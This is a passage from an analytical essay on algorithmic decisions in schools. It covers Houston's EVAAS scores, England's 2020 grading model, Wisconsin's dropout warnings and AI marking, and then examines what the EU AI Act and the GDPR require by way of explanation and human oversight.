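Finding an error might not have helped her either. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score alone. SAS would have to run the whole district's analysis again, which would cost more money and could change other teachers' scores.

The judge compared the case to an earlier one, in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over a drug test. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the laboratory samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. The judge found that the teachers needed more than a description of EVAAS, just as the controllers had needed more than a description of the laboratory's general methods. He allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that the district had denied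 them a fair procedure, but did not issue a final verdict on it. He rejected their other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection to effective teaching. The law lets a government use a crude measure, so he did not have to decide how well the scores measured teaching.

The district had already stopped using EVAAS, and it settled in October 2017. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel of district and teaching staff to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 for legal costs.

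A feature attribution would not have solved the teachers' problem. It might have shown a teacher that her pupils' reading results had lowered her rating, but not whether SAS had the right results. She needed the data, a way to repeat the calculation, and someone with the power to correct errors. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its software. He reasoned that if a public body cannot treat people fairly while using a secret algorithm for dismissals, it should drop the policy, and the company can keep its software secret. His reasoning is close to Robbins's view that institutions should avoid opaque models where reasons are essential.

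The district also argued that the score was only one factor and that the officer hearing a teacher's case could disregard it. The judge did not believe an officer could freely do so when the district had an official goal of removing low-scoring teachers. The teachers also alleged that the district made supervisors align their classroom ratings with the scores, which the district denied. If the allegation was true, a supervisor's poor rating would have looked like independent confirmation of a poor score even though the score had influenced it.

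### England: a published method without usable reasons

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, was much more open about its method, but this did not give pupils a useful explanation of why they had got a particular grade. After the government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic, Ofqual asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade in each subject and to rank the pupils. Its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), describes how grades were then decided. For each school and subject, a model predicted how many pupils would get each grade, using the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for how well the 2020 group had done in previous exams. Exam boards then gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

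If a teacher predicted an A for four of her 20 pupils but the model allowed only two As, the pupils she had ranked third and fourth would get a B.

Ofqual had good reasons not to rely on the predictions alone. The predictions would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that pupils usually take at 18, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year, and some schools were more generous than others. When Ofqual tested the model on results from 2019, it was accurate to within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But by this standard, a B counts as accurate for a pupil who should have had an A, and a pupil can lose a university place over that difference.

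Ofqual considered how easily it could explain each possible model to schools. The published method was a good global explanation, and even showed that small groups had an advantage. Where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting earlier years, the model gave more weight to teachers' predictions, which were usually generous.

An explanation for a single pupil would have been much less satisfying. The boy ranked third could have learned that he got a B because his teacher had ranked two classmates above him and few earlier pupils at his school had got an A. According to a counterfactual explanation, he would have got an A if those earlier pupils had done better. That explanation would have been faithful and easy to understand, but he could not have acted on it. It would also have given him a reason to reject the decision, since he could fairly have objected that other people's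 results should not determine his grade.

Pupils had few ways to challenge their grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) barred schools from telling pupils their predicted grades or ranks before the results came out. Afterwards, pupils could appeal only through their school, and only over mistakes such as wrong data. They could not challenge their teachers' predictions or rankings. Ofqual argued that nobody was better placed than teachers to judge what their pupils would have achieved, and that moving one pupil up the ranking would move others down. Individual appeals were hard to allow for a similar reason in Houston, where correcting one score could have changed the rest. Pupils could also sit the exam in the autumn and keep the better grade, but by then their university courses might have started.

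Exam boards issued the A-level results on 13 August, and the government reversed its grading policy four days later. AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020) attributes the reversal to anger over thousands of lowered grades. According to Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level*, students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

Appeals made much less difference. According to provisional official figures in FE News' *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level*, schools challenged 31,435 of 6.0 million grades, and exam boards changed 4,650 of them. The most common reason was an error by the school. Most of the pupils who objected to the method no longer needed to appeal by then, so the figures do not show how many would have tried. But the appeal rules would not have helped them, because the model had graded them as Ofqual intended,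 and only a political decision could change their grades.

### Wisconsin: warnings that pupils never saw

Teachers in Houston and pupils in England knew that a model had been used to assess them, but some pupils in Wisconsin found out from a journalist. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, as a score from 0 to 100. The model used more than 40 pieces of information, including test results, race and family income. School staff could look up the scores online, and high school counsellors mainly used them to decide which new pupils to consider first.

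Staff saw an overall rating of low, moderate or high risk, and separate ratings in four areas. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* defines these areas roughly as follows.

| Area | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 12.5 to 20 days missed in the past year | More than 20 days missed |
| Behaviour | Suspended for more than half a day but less than 3 days | Suspended or expelled for 3 days or more |
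| Changes of school | One in the past year | More than one |
| Tests | Scores typical of pupils at moderate overall risk | Scores typical of pupils at high overall risk |

A counsellor could easily mistake these ratings for the reasons behind the overall rating, but they were not a feature attribution. The department applied the same cut-offs to everyone, regardless of how much each area had affected a pupil's score. None of the four areas covered the pupil's school, race or family income, which the model also used. A pupil could therefore have a worrying score and four reassuring ratings, and the counsellor would not see why. The department's web page did mention "student demographic attributes", but *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), by the news organisation The Markup, found that many teachers and administrators did not know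 the model used race. Educators also told The Markup that they had received little training.

The Markup reported that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) concluded from nearly a decade of data that the system sorted pupils accurately. These findings are compatible. About 30% of pupils rated high-risk did not graduate on time, compared with just over 3% of those rated low-risk. The rating was therefore a reasonable guide to whom a counsellor should see first, but a poor forecast of whether a particular high-risk pupil would graduate on time.

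The word "high" made the high-risk rating easy to misunderstand. A pupil got this rating if his score was below 78.5 even after the department added the margin of error, so a pupil with an estimated 70% chance of graduating on time could be rated high-risk. Counsellors would probably have learned more from one sentence, "seven in ten pupils with this rating graduate on time", than from the four area ratings.

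The two investigations also reached different conclusions about race. The Markup found that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students. Perdomo and colleagues found that the predictions were more accurate for non-White students than for White students, but that schools following them could put White students ahead of non-White students who were equally at risk. Both findings could be true, because a count of false alarms does not compare students at the same level of risk. A counsellor who read explanations one student at a time would not see either pattern.

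Pupils did not know about their ratings, so they could not question them. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black high school students, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, describe their shock at learning about the system from a reporter. Newton objected that a high-risk label does not motivate anyone to graduate. Townsend thought the state should use the information to improve schools in high-risk areas instead of labelling children.

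Perdomo and colleagues came to a similar view through statistics. Wisconsin's schools are so segregated by income that facts about a pupil's school and district predict dropping out almost as well as the full model. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The state could therefore have done at least as much good by directing help to struggling schools, without scoring any pupils. They add that such a policy is easier to justify, because nobody has to explain what one child's probability of dropping out means. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If it works best for those at greatest risk, individual scores are more useful. A policy based on schools would also miss struggling pupils in successful schools.

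It is unclear whether the warnings helped anybody. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores were just either side of the line between two risk categories. These pupils are nearly alike, so a difference in their graduation rates should come from the rating and whatever the school did about it. A higher-risk rating seemed to raise a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%. The result may be weak because staff did not know what to do with the scores. The department recommended that schools look at high-risk pupils first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) it never specified how schools should act on a score or systematically recorded what they did.

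In October 2023, about six months after The Markup's investigation, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) withdrew the scores. In its letter to districts, the department wrote about exploring tools that would meet schools' current needs, but did not mention accuracy or race.

*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) describes a more recent system, which recommends high school programmes in New York City and leaves the choice to families. The recommendations are based partly on graduation rates and safety ratings for whole schools, although pupils apply to particular programmes within them. A reason such as "over 95% of pupils here graduate" might therefore be wrong about the programme. The researchers checked earlier pupils' records and found that 91% of programmes at such schools had graduation rates of at least 90%, so the reason would usually be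 close to the truth. A family that doubted it could apply elsewhere.

### Teachers who had to explain an AI's marks

Language models now mark pupils' schoolwork and write comments that look like personal explanations. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried such a system in 33 classes, where pupils handed in 936 pieces of work. The system gave each piece a score and written comments, and the teacher reviewed both before returning a grade.

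Teachers valued the comments more than the scores. One teacher had set an assessment out of 10, but the system marked some pupils out of 20. Another found that it took off points for things not in the marking criteria. In a survey returned by 13 teachers, 57% found the comments clear and useful, but 18% called them incorrect or misleading.

Pupils noticed problems too. An English teacher reported that pupils had received positive comments with a low score and wanted to know whether the grade was accurate and what it meant. The comments helped by giving the pupils something to compare the score with. But the teacher had to account for a mark she had not given. She could not find out how the system had arrived at it, so to answer honestly she would have had to mark the work again. Tian and colleagues did not speak to the pupils, so these are teachers' accounts of what pupils thought.

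Some teachers avoid this trouble by giving AI only work they can check. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Teachers who would let AI mark work insisted on giving it a rubric, a written list of what earns marks. Nine of the 13 accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none let AI draft the learning objectives. Farooq and colleagues conclude that teachers delegate a task when they can compare the output with something outside the model, such as a textbook or rubric, that defines a correct result.

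This is close to Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. But here the teacher can check a mark against a rubric, whether or not the AI explains it.

Several teachers in government schools would not use AI to mark quizzes, even though they could check its marks against the answers, because their pupils looked for signs that the teacher had made an effort. Explaining the marks would not have met this objection. Participants also took a statement that AI had helped with the marking as a sign of whether the teacher had looked at the work. A pupil who asks why he got 6 out of 10 may therefore also want to know whether anyone read his answers.

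Checking also takes time and subject knowledge, and private schools gave teachers more support with it than government schools did. One government school teacher had 50 to 70 students per class, while a private school teacher had 6 to 12. Farooq and colleagues asked people what they did or would do but did not watch them work, so teachers may check less often than they said.

### Tutors who oversaw a learning assistant

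Checking an AI's behaviour can also become a job in itself. At Saarland University in Germany, eight tutors on a statistics course spent three months overseeing an AI assistant that 159 students used for exercises. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave them four questionnaires (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026). Each tutor had to read at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved. If every student had one conversation a week and no two tutors read the same one, this minimum would cover about a quarter of the conversations.

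The tutors found the work repetitive. In the workshops they called it boring, tedious and tiring, and one eventually did not want to read any more. Some also benefited from it, for example by getting ideas for helping their own students. But they had become tutors to help students, and several felt that reading old conversations did not do that. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons" and said that the length of time was not the problem.

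The tutors also could not tell whether their corrections changed how the assistant behaved. For the first two months they changed nothing, because the lecturer sensibly wanted to be sure of their quality before letting them affect students. The tutors were also unsure what they were aiming for. One noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and doing the opposite in another.

In week 9, the researchers changed the tutors' software so that tutors could choose which conversations to read, share interesting ones with each other, get comments on their own feedback and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer. Seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes. They liked choosing their conversations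 and discussing them, but all eight still raised doubts about their impact. Faas and colleagues argue that better software cannot resolve these doubts if overseers never see the effects of their interventions.

The study involved eight people on one course, and the researchers introduced all the changes together near the end of term, so it cannot show which of them helped. But it suggests a problem that a half-hour experiment would miss, which is that a tutor who catches a mistake in week 2 and sees it again in week 8 has less reason to look for the next one. This suggests that schools with a placement system should tell teachers what happened after they overruled it, because otherwise teachers may not read even good explanations.

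### Students who would rather not ask

Teachers can answer questions that an explanation leaves open, but only if students ask. The eight graduate students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* often preferred not to, which helps to explain why they relied on AI more than on the experts they trusted. They feared looking incompetent, and one did not want to bother the teaching assistants. They could use AI at two in the morning without being judged. One student knew that AI made mistakes but valued being able to check its answers privately.

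The students said that sources would make them more willing to trust the AI system's answers, but they were already using it for other reasons. If this is typical, better explanations might change what students think of an AI system without changing how much they use it. We can't tell from the interviews how common this is, because all eight students were studying computer science and the researchers recorded only what they said about their habits.

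The same reluctance could affect appeals. A boy who is too embarrassed to ask for help with fractions may also not ask why he is in the remedial group. If a school gives explanations only on request, it will probably hear mostly from confident pupils and from parents who know how schools work. It would do better to give every pupil, at the time of placement, a short explanation and the name of someone who can change the placement.

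### The power to act on an explanation

People in schools who spot a wrong recommendation may not be able to do anything about it, whereas participants in most experiments can reject it with a click. Houston's teachers could not get a score recalculated, and the tutors in Saarland could not correct the assistant themselves. Suppose a placement system makes 20 errors in 100 cases and a teacher recognises 14 of them. If the school lets her change only half of those 14 placements, she corrects 7 errors. An explanation that helped her recognise two more errors would lead to one more correction, while letting her change all 14 placements would lead to 7 more.

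None of these cases isolates the effect of an explanation, so they cannot show that explanations matter less than authority. Houston combined secret scores with the threat of dismissal, and teachers might have fought a transparent system just as hard if it had led to their dismissal. England published its method but also lowered thousands of grades. If the model had raised them instead, few pupils would have asked how it worked. The comparison by Perdomo and colleagues comes closest to an experiment, but it estimates the effect of a pupil's risk category. Counsellors saw the same kinds of rating for pupils on both sides of the cutoff between categories, so the comparison cannot show whether those ratings helped.

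The three disputes are also not a fair sample of how schools use algorithms. Lawyers and journalists look into systems that upset people, and a system that placed pupils well without complaints would leave few public records. The interviews have a different bias, because people who agree to discuss AI may have stronger views about it than their colleagues.

Wisconsin could easily have learned much more by running an experiment. It had hundreds of school districts and a single website, so it could have shown the reasons for each score in a random half of the districts and only the score in the rest. If counsellors had then recorded which pupils they helped, and how, the state could have compared graduation rates four years later. It could also have checked whether counsellors who read the reasons were more likely to set aside a rating that turned out to be wrong.

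## What law and official guidance require

If a school in the European Union used the placement system, it would be subject to the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Some of their rules are meant to help the teacher oversee the system and notice its errors, and others to help the pupil and his parents contest the outcome. The teacher and the family need different information for these purposes, and the experiments on how people use advice mainly concern oversight.

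### Which school systems are high-risk

The AI Act's main duties on transparency and oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III to the Act lists high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the four in education: deciding admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education suits someone, and detecting prohibited behaviour by students, such as cheating in exams.

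The placement system falls under the third. The European Commission's published examples include a tool that recommends to educators whether a student belongs in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class.

A developer can claim an exemption from the high-risk label for a system with a minor task, such as averaging marks that a teacher has already given, unless the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as a pupil's risk of missing the standard. The developer also can't avoid the label just by leaving the final decision to a teacher, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, according to the European Commission's draft.

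Under the EU AI Act, a program that recommends exercises may or may not count as high-risk. The European Commission's examples treat a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades, but not a pronunciation program whose feedback only the student uses. The Act is therefore strictest about recommendations that affect a pupil's record. This is sensible for preventing harm, but it means the strictest rules don't cover many of the programs from which pupils might learn to judge advice for themselves.

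### What the teacher needs for oversight

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that give the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups. If the developer knows that the placement system is less accurate for recent arrivals, the school should find this in the instructions.

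Article 13 doesn't clearly require a reason for each recommendation. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A developer could argue that a teacher can interpret a calibrated figure of 72% with the help of good instructions. A regulator could reply that the teacher can't use the figure appropriately without knowing what it is based on. Feature attributions are one way to meet the requirement, but the Act doesn't prescribe them.

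*Article 14*, in the same European Commission text, concerns the people who oversee the system. The developer must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
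- stop the system.

The clause on automation bias specifically mentions systems that make recommendations. Article 26 also requires the school to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A teacher who can't change a placement without permission that she rarely gets arguably lacks that authority.

People can be aware of automation bias and still be unable to tell which recommendations are wrong. Suppose the teacher in the earlier calculation who had no explanation is warned about automation bias, and the warning only makes her more suspicious. She now follows both right and wrong recommendations 10 percentage points less often. She would catch 12 of the system's 20 errors instead of 10, but her accuracy would fall from 74% to 68%.

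The Act also has a general duty on AI literacy, which the EU recently weakened. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to take measures to support it, and they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. A school could probably comply by offering a short course, even if its teachers became no better at spotting errors.

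### The pupil's rights over his data

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The boy's parents could use this right to check his fractions mark and homework record, regardless of who decided his placement.

Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person also has the right to ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, adds that such decisions should not concern a child, but recitals are not binding by themselves.

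People subject to these decisions can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved". It is less clear whether a pupil can get this information when a teacher makes the final decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice read "solely" broadly, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

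By the same reasoning, the 72% figure could count as an automated decision if the teacher almost always followed the system's recommendations, but probably not if she regularly reached her own view and overruled the system. The boy might therefore have a weaker right to an explanation under the GDPR if his teacher was more conscientious. That makes some sense, since she could give her own reasons, but the parents may not know how much she relied on the system. Even her rate of agreement wouldn't show this, because she might have chosen the same groups without it.

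### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more. It had told CK that certain social and demographic data had been "given equal weighting". The court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand her score, but the company gave her nothing further. The City of Vienna then refused to enforce the ruling, so CK sued again.

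The second court had reason to think that the company's information was false, because the score it had sent CK showed very good credit, although the phone company had turned her down for bad credit. The court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled her to all of this.

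The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The Court reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it.

The GDPR requires information that is concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step is not enough, even if it is complete and accurate. If the boy's parents received a neural network's millions of numbers, they would still not know what to dispute. The explanation has to let people understand which of their personal data the system used. The organisation can't use the system's complexity as an excuse.

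For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation. The school could tell the boy's parents:

> The system used your son's fractions mark (47), his homework record (five pieces missing) and his attendance. With a fractions mark of 58, it would have recommended the ordinary group.

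This would probably come close to what the Court has in mind. The parents could look at the test again, and they could object if the school had lost two pieces of homework. But if the system had also used his home address, the school would have to say so.

The word "actually" also means that a language model's rationale would not meet the standard if the reasons it gave had not affected the output, even if they were sensible and easy to read. The law therefore requires faithfulness, at least in principle. The Court also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the score it had sent CK and the assessment that led to her rejection.

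CK would have needed other people's scores to check the explanation herself, but she did not gain an automatic right to them. When an organisation says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't replace that decision with a general exclusion for trade secrets. This partly answers the earlier objection that nobody can check an explanation, since an authority with access to the system could check it on the family's behalf.

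### Article 86 and the date it applies

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI, so the decision need not be "solely" automated. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the article applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of almost any high-risk system in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

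The boy's parents could therefore ask the school, as well as the developer, why he was in the remedial group. The school would have to say how his teacher had used the system. A feature attribution alone would not be enough, because it describes only the system's recommendation, not the teacher's decision.

The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides an equivalent one. It could still matter a good deal for schools, since a teacher usually makes the final decision.

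The EU has postponed many of the Act's other rules. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date of the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delayed rules include the classification rules and Articles 13, 14 and 26. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that governments had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

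Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows this date as unchanged, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date.

But the right may have little effect yet, because it concerns high-risk systems and the rule that makes a system high-risk is among those postponed. A family could argue that the right already applies, since Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists.

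Article 111 also exempts from the Act any high-risk system already on the market before the postponed rules start in December 2027, unless its design later changes significantly. Later copies of such a system are exempt too if the design stays the same. Every system that schools use today is already on the market, so a school could argue that Article 86 doesn't yet cover it.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If this includes state schools, a boy placed at 11 in autumn 2026 could be nearly 15 before all the rules cover the system that placed him. A private school might be able to use an unchanged system indefinitely.

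The table shows how the rules would apply to his placement.

| Rule | Who receives information | What they should receive | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Pupil or parents | His data and, if the decision counts as automated, an explanation of how the system used them | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | School | Instructions on accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output | 2 December 2027; later or never for some older systems |
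| AI Act, Article 14 | Teacher | The means to understand, question and override the recommendation | Same as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Pupil or parents | The system's role and the main elements of the teacher's decision | 2 August 2026, but possibly no effect yet on existing systems |

### Guidance for schools, and a comparison with the United States

Official guidance can cover programs that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, though it is not binding. The European Commission's ethical guidelines for educators, first published in 2022, contain questions for schools to consider about an AI system, such as whether teachers can intervene and whether the school has a way of preventing over-reliance. A school would do best to raise such questions before it buys a system, when the developer has the most reason to answer.

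In the same year, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, published *Artificial Intelligence and Education*, by Holmes, Persson and colleagues. The report examined AI in education in terms of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and pointed out how little independent evidence there was that the tools worked. Even a perfect explanation of one placement would not show that the tool behind it works.

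US federal law has no general right like the one in Article 86. The Houston teachers relied on the constitutional right to a fair procedure, which protected them because they could lose their jobs. A pupil who was only moved to another mathematics group would probably find it harder to show the loss of something the Constitution protects. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 lets parents inspect school records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. Parents could use it to find a wrong mark, but it doesn't entitle them to the reasons for a placement.

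The two systems also treat trade secrets differently. The judge in Houston left the software secret, while the Court of Justice requires a court or authority to examine the secret and decide how much to disclose.

### Whether people can do what the law expects

Article 14 is based on the assumption that people can oversee an AI system effectively if they have suitable tools and information. Ben Green disputed this kind of assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies require, and that the policies can do harm by making it easier for governments to justify using flawed algorithms. Green also argued that limits on "solely" automated decisions offer superficial protection, because an institution can avoid them by adding a person who has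 little effect on the decision.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* applies these criticisms to the Act. It adds that overseers may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely control. The teacher could be in this position if she had to sign 150 placements in an afternoon. She would have little chance of finding the errors but would have to answer for them when a parent complained.

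Much of the experimental evidence described earlier supports Green, although people caught more errors in the large mazes, where the explanation made the errors easy to see. Article 14's requirements are therefore probably realistic for a program that marks algebra line by line, but much less realistic for one that predicts in September which students will fail in June.

Regulators also need a way to find out whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which are expensive and depend on the setting. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that teachers had attended a course on automation bias. In an experiment, the inspector could give teachers 100 past cases, 20 with a planted error in the marks or homework record, and count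 how many errors they found and how many sound recommendations they rejected. Since Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", the experiment is the better test, at least for systems that many schools use.

Green proposes requiring institutions to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to submit the justification for public review. A single school could hardly do this, but an education ministry could.

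This criticism applies less to the right to an explanation. According to the Court of Justice, the right's main purpose is to let people contest decisions, and it can serve that purpose even if explanations never make teachers better at judging advice. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge AI decisions. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry, says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

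Suppose an explanation doesn't change the teacher's mind about the boy, but his father learns from it that the school counted five pieces of homework as missing. The father can produce two of them and ask for a new decision. If the school still chooses the remedial group, the placement is no more accurate than before, but the father has been able to respond to the reasons for it. This is close to the earlier ethical argument that people are owed reasons for decisions about themselves.

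Families may not understand an explanation or may fail to spot the error in it. Article 86 also gives them only a right to the explanation and, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, no right to contest the decision or have a person reconsider it. Unless national law or the school's own rules provide an appeal, the father could receive a clear account of a mistake and still have no way to make the school correct it.
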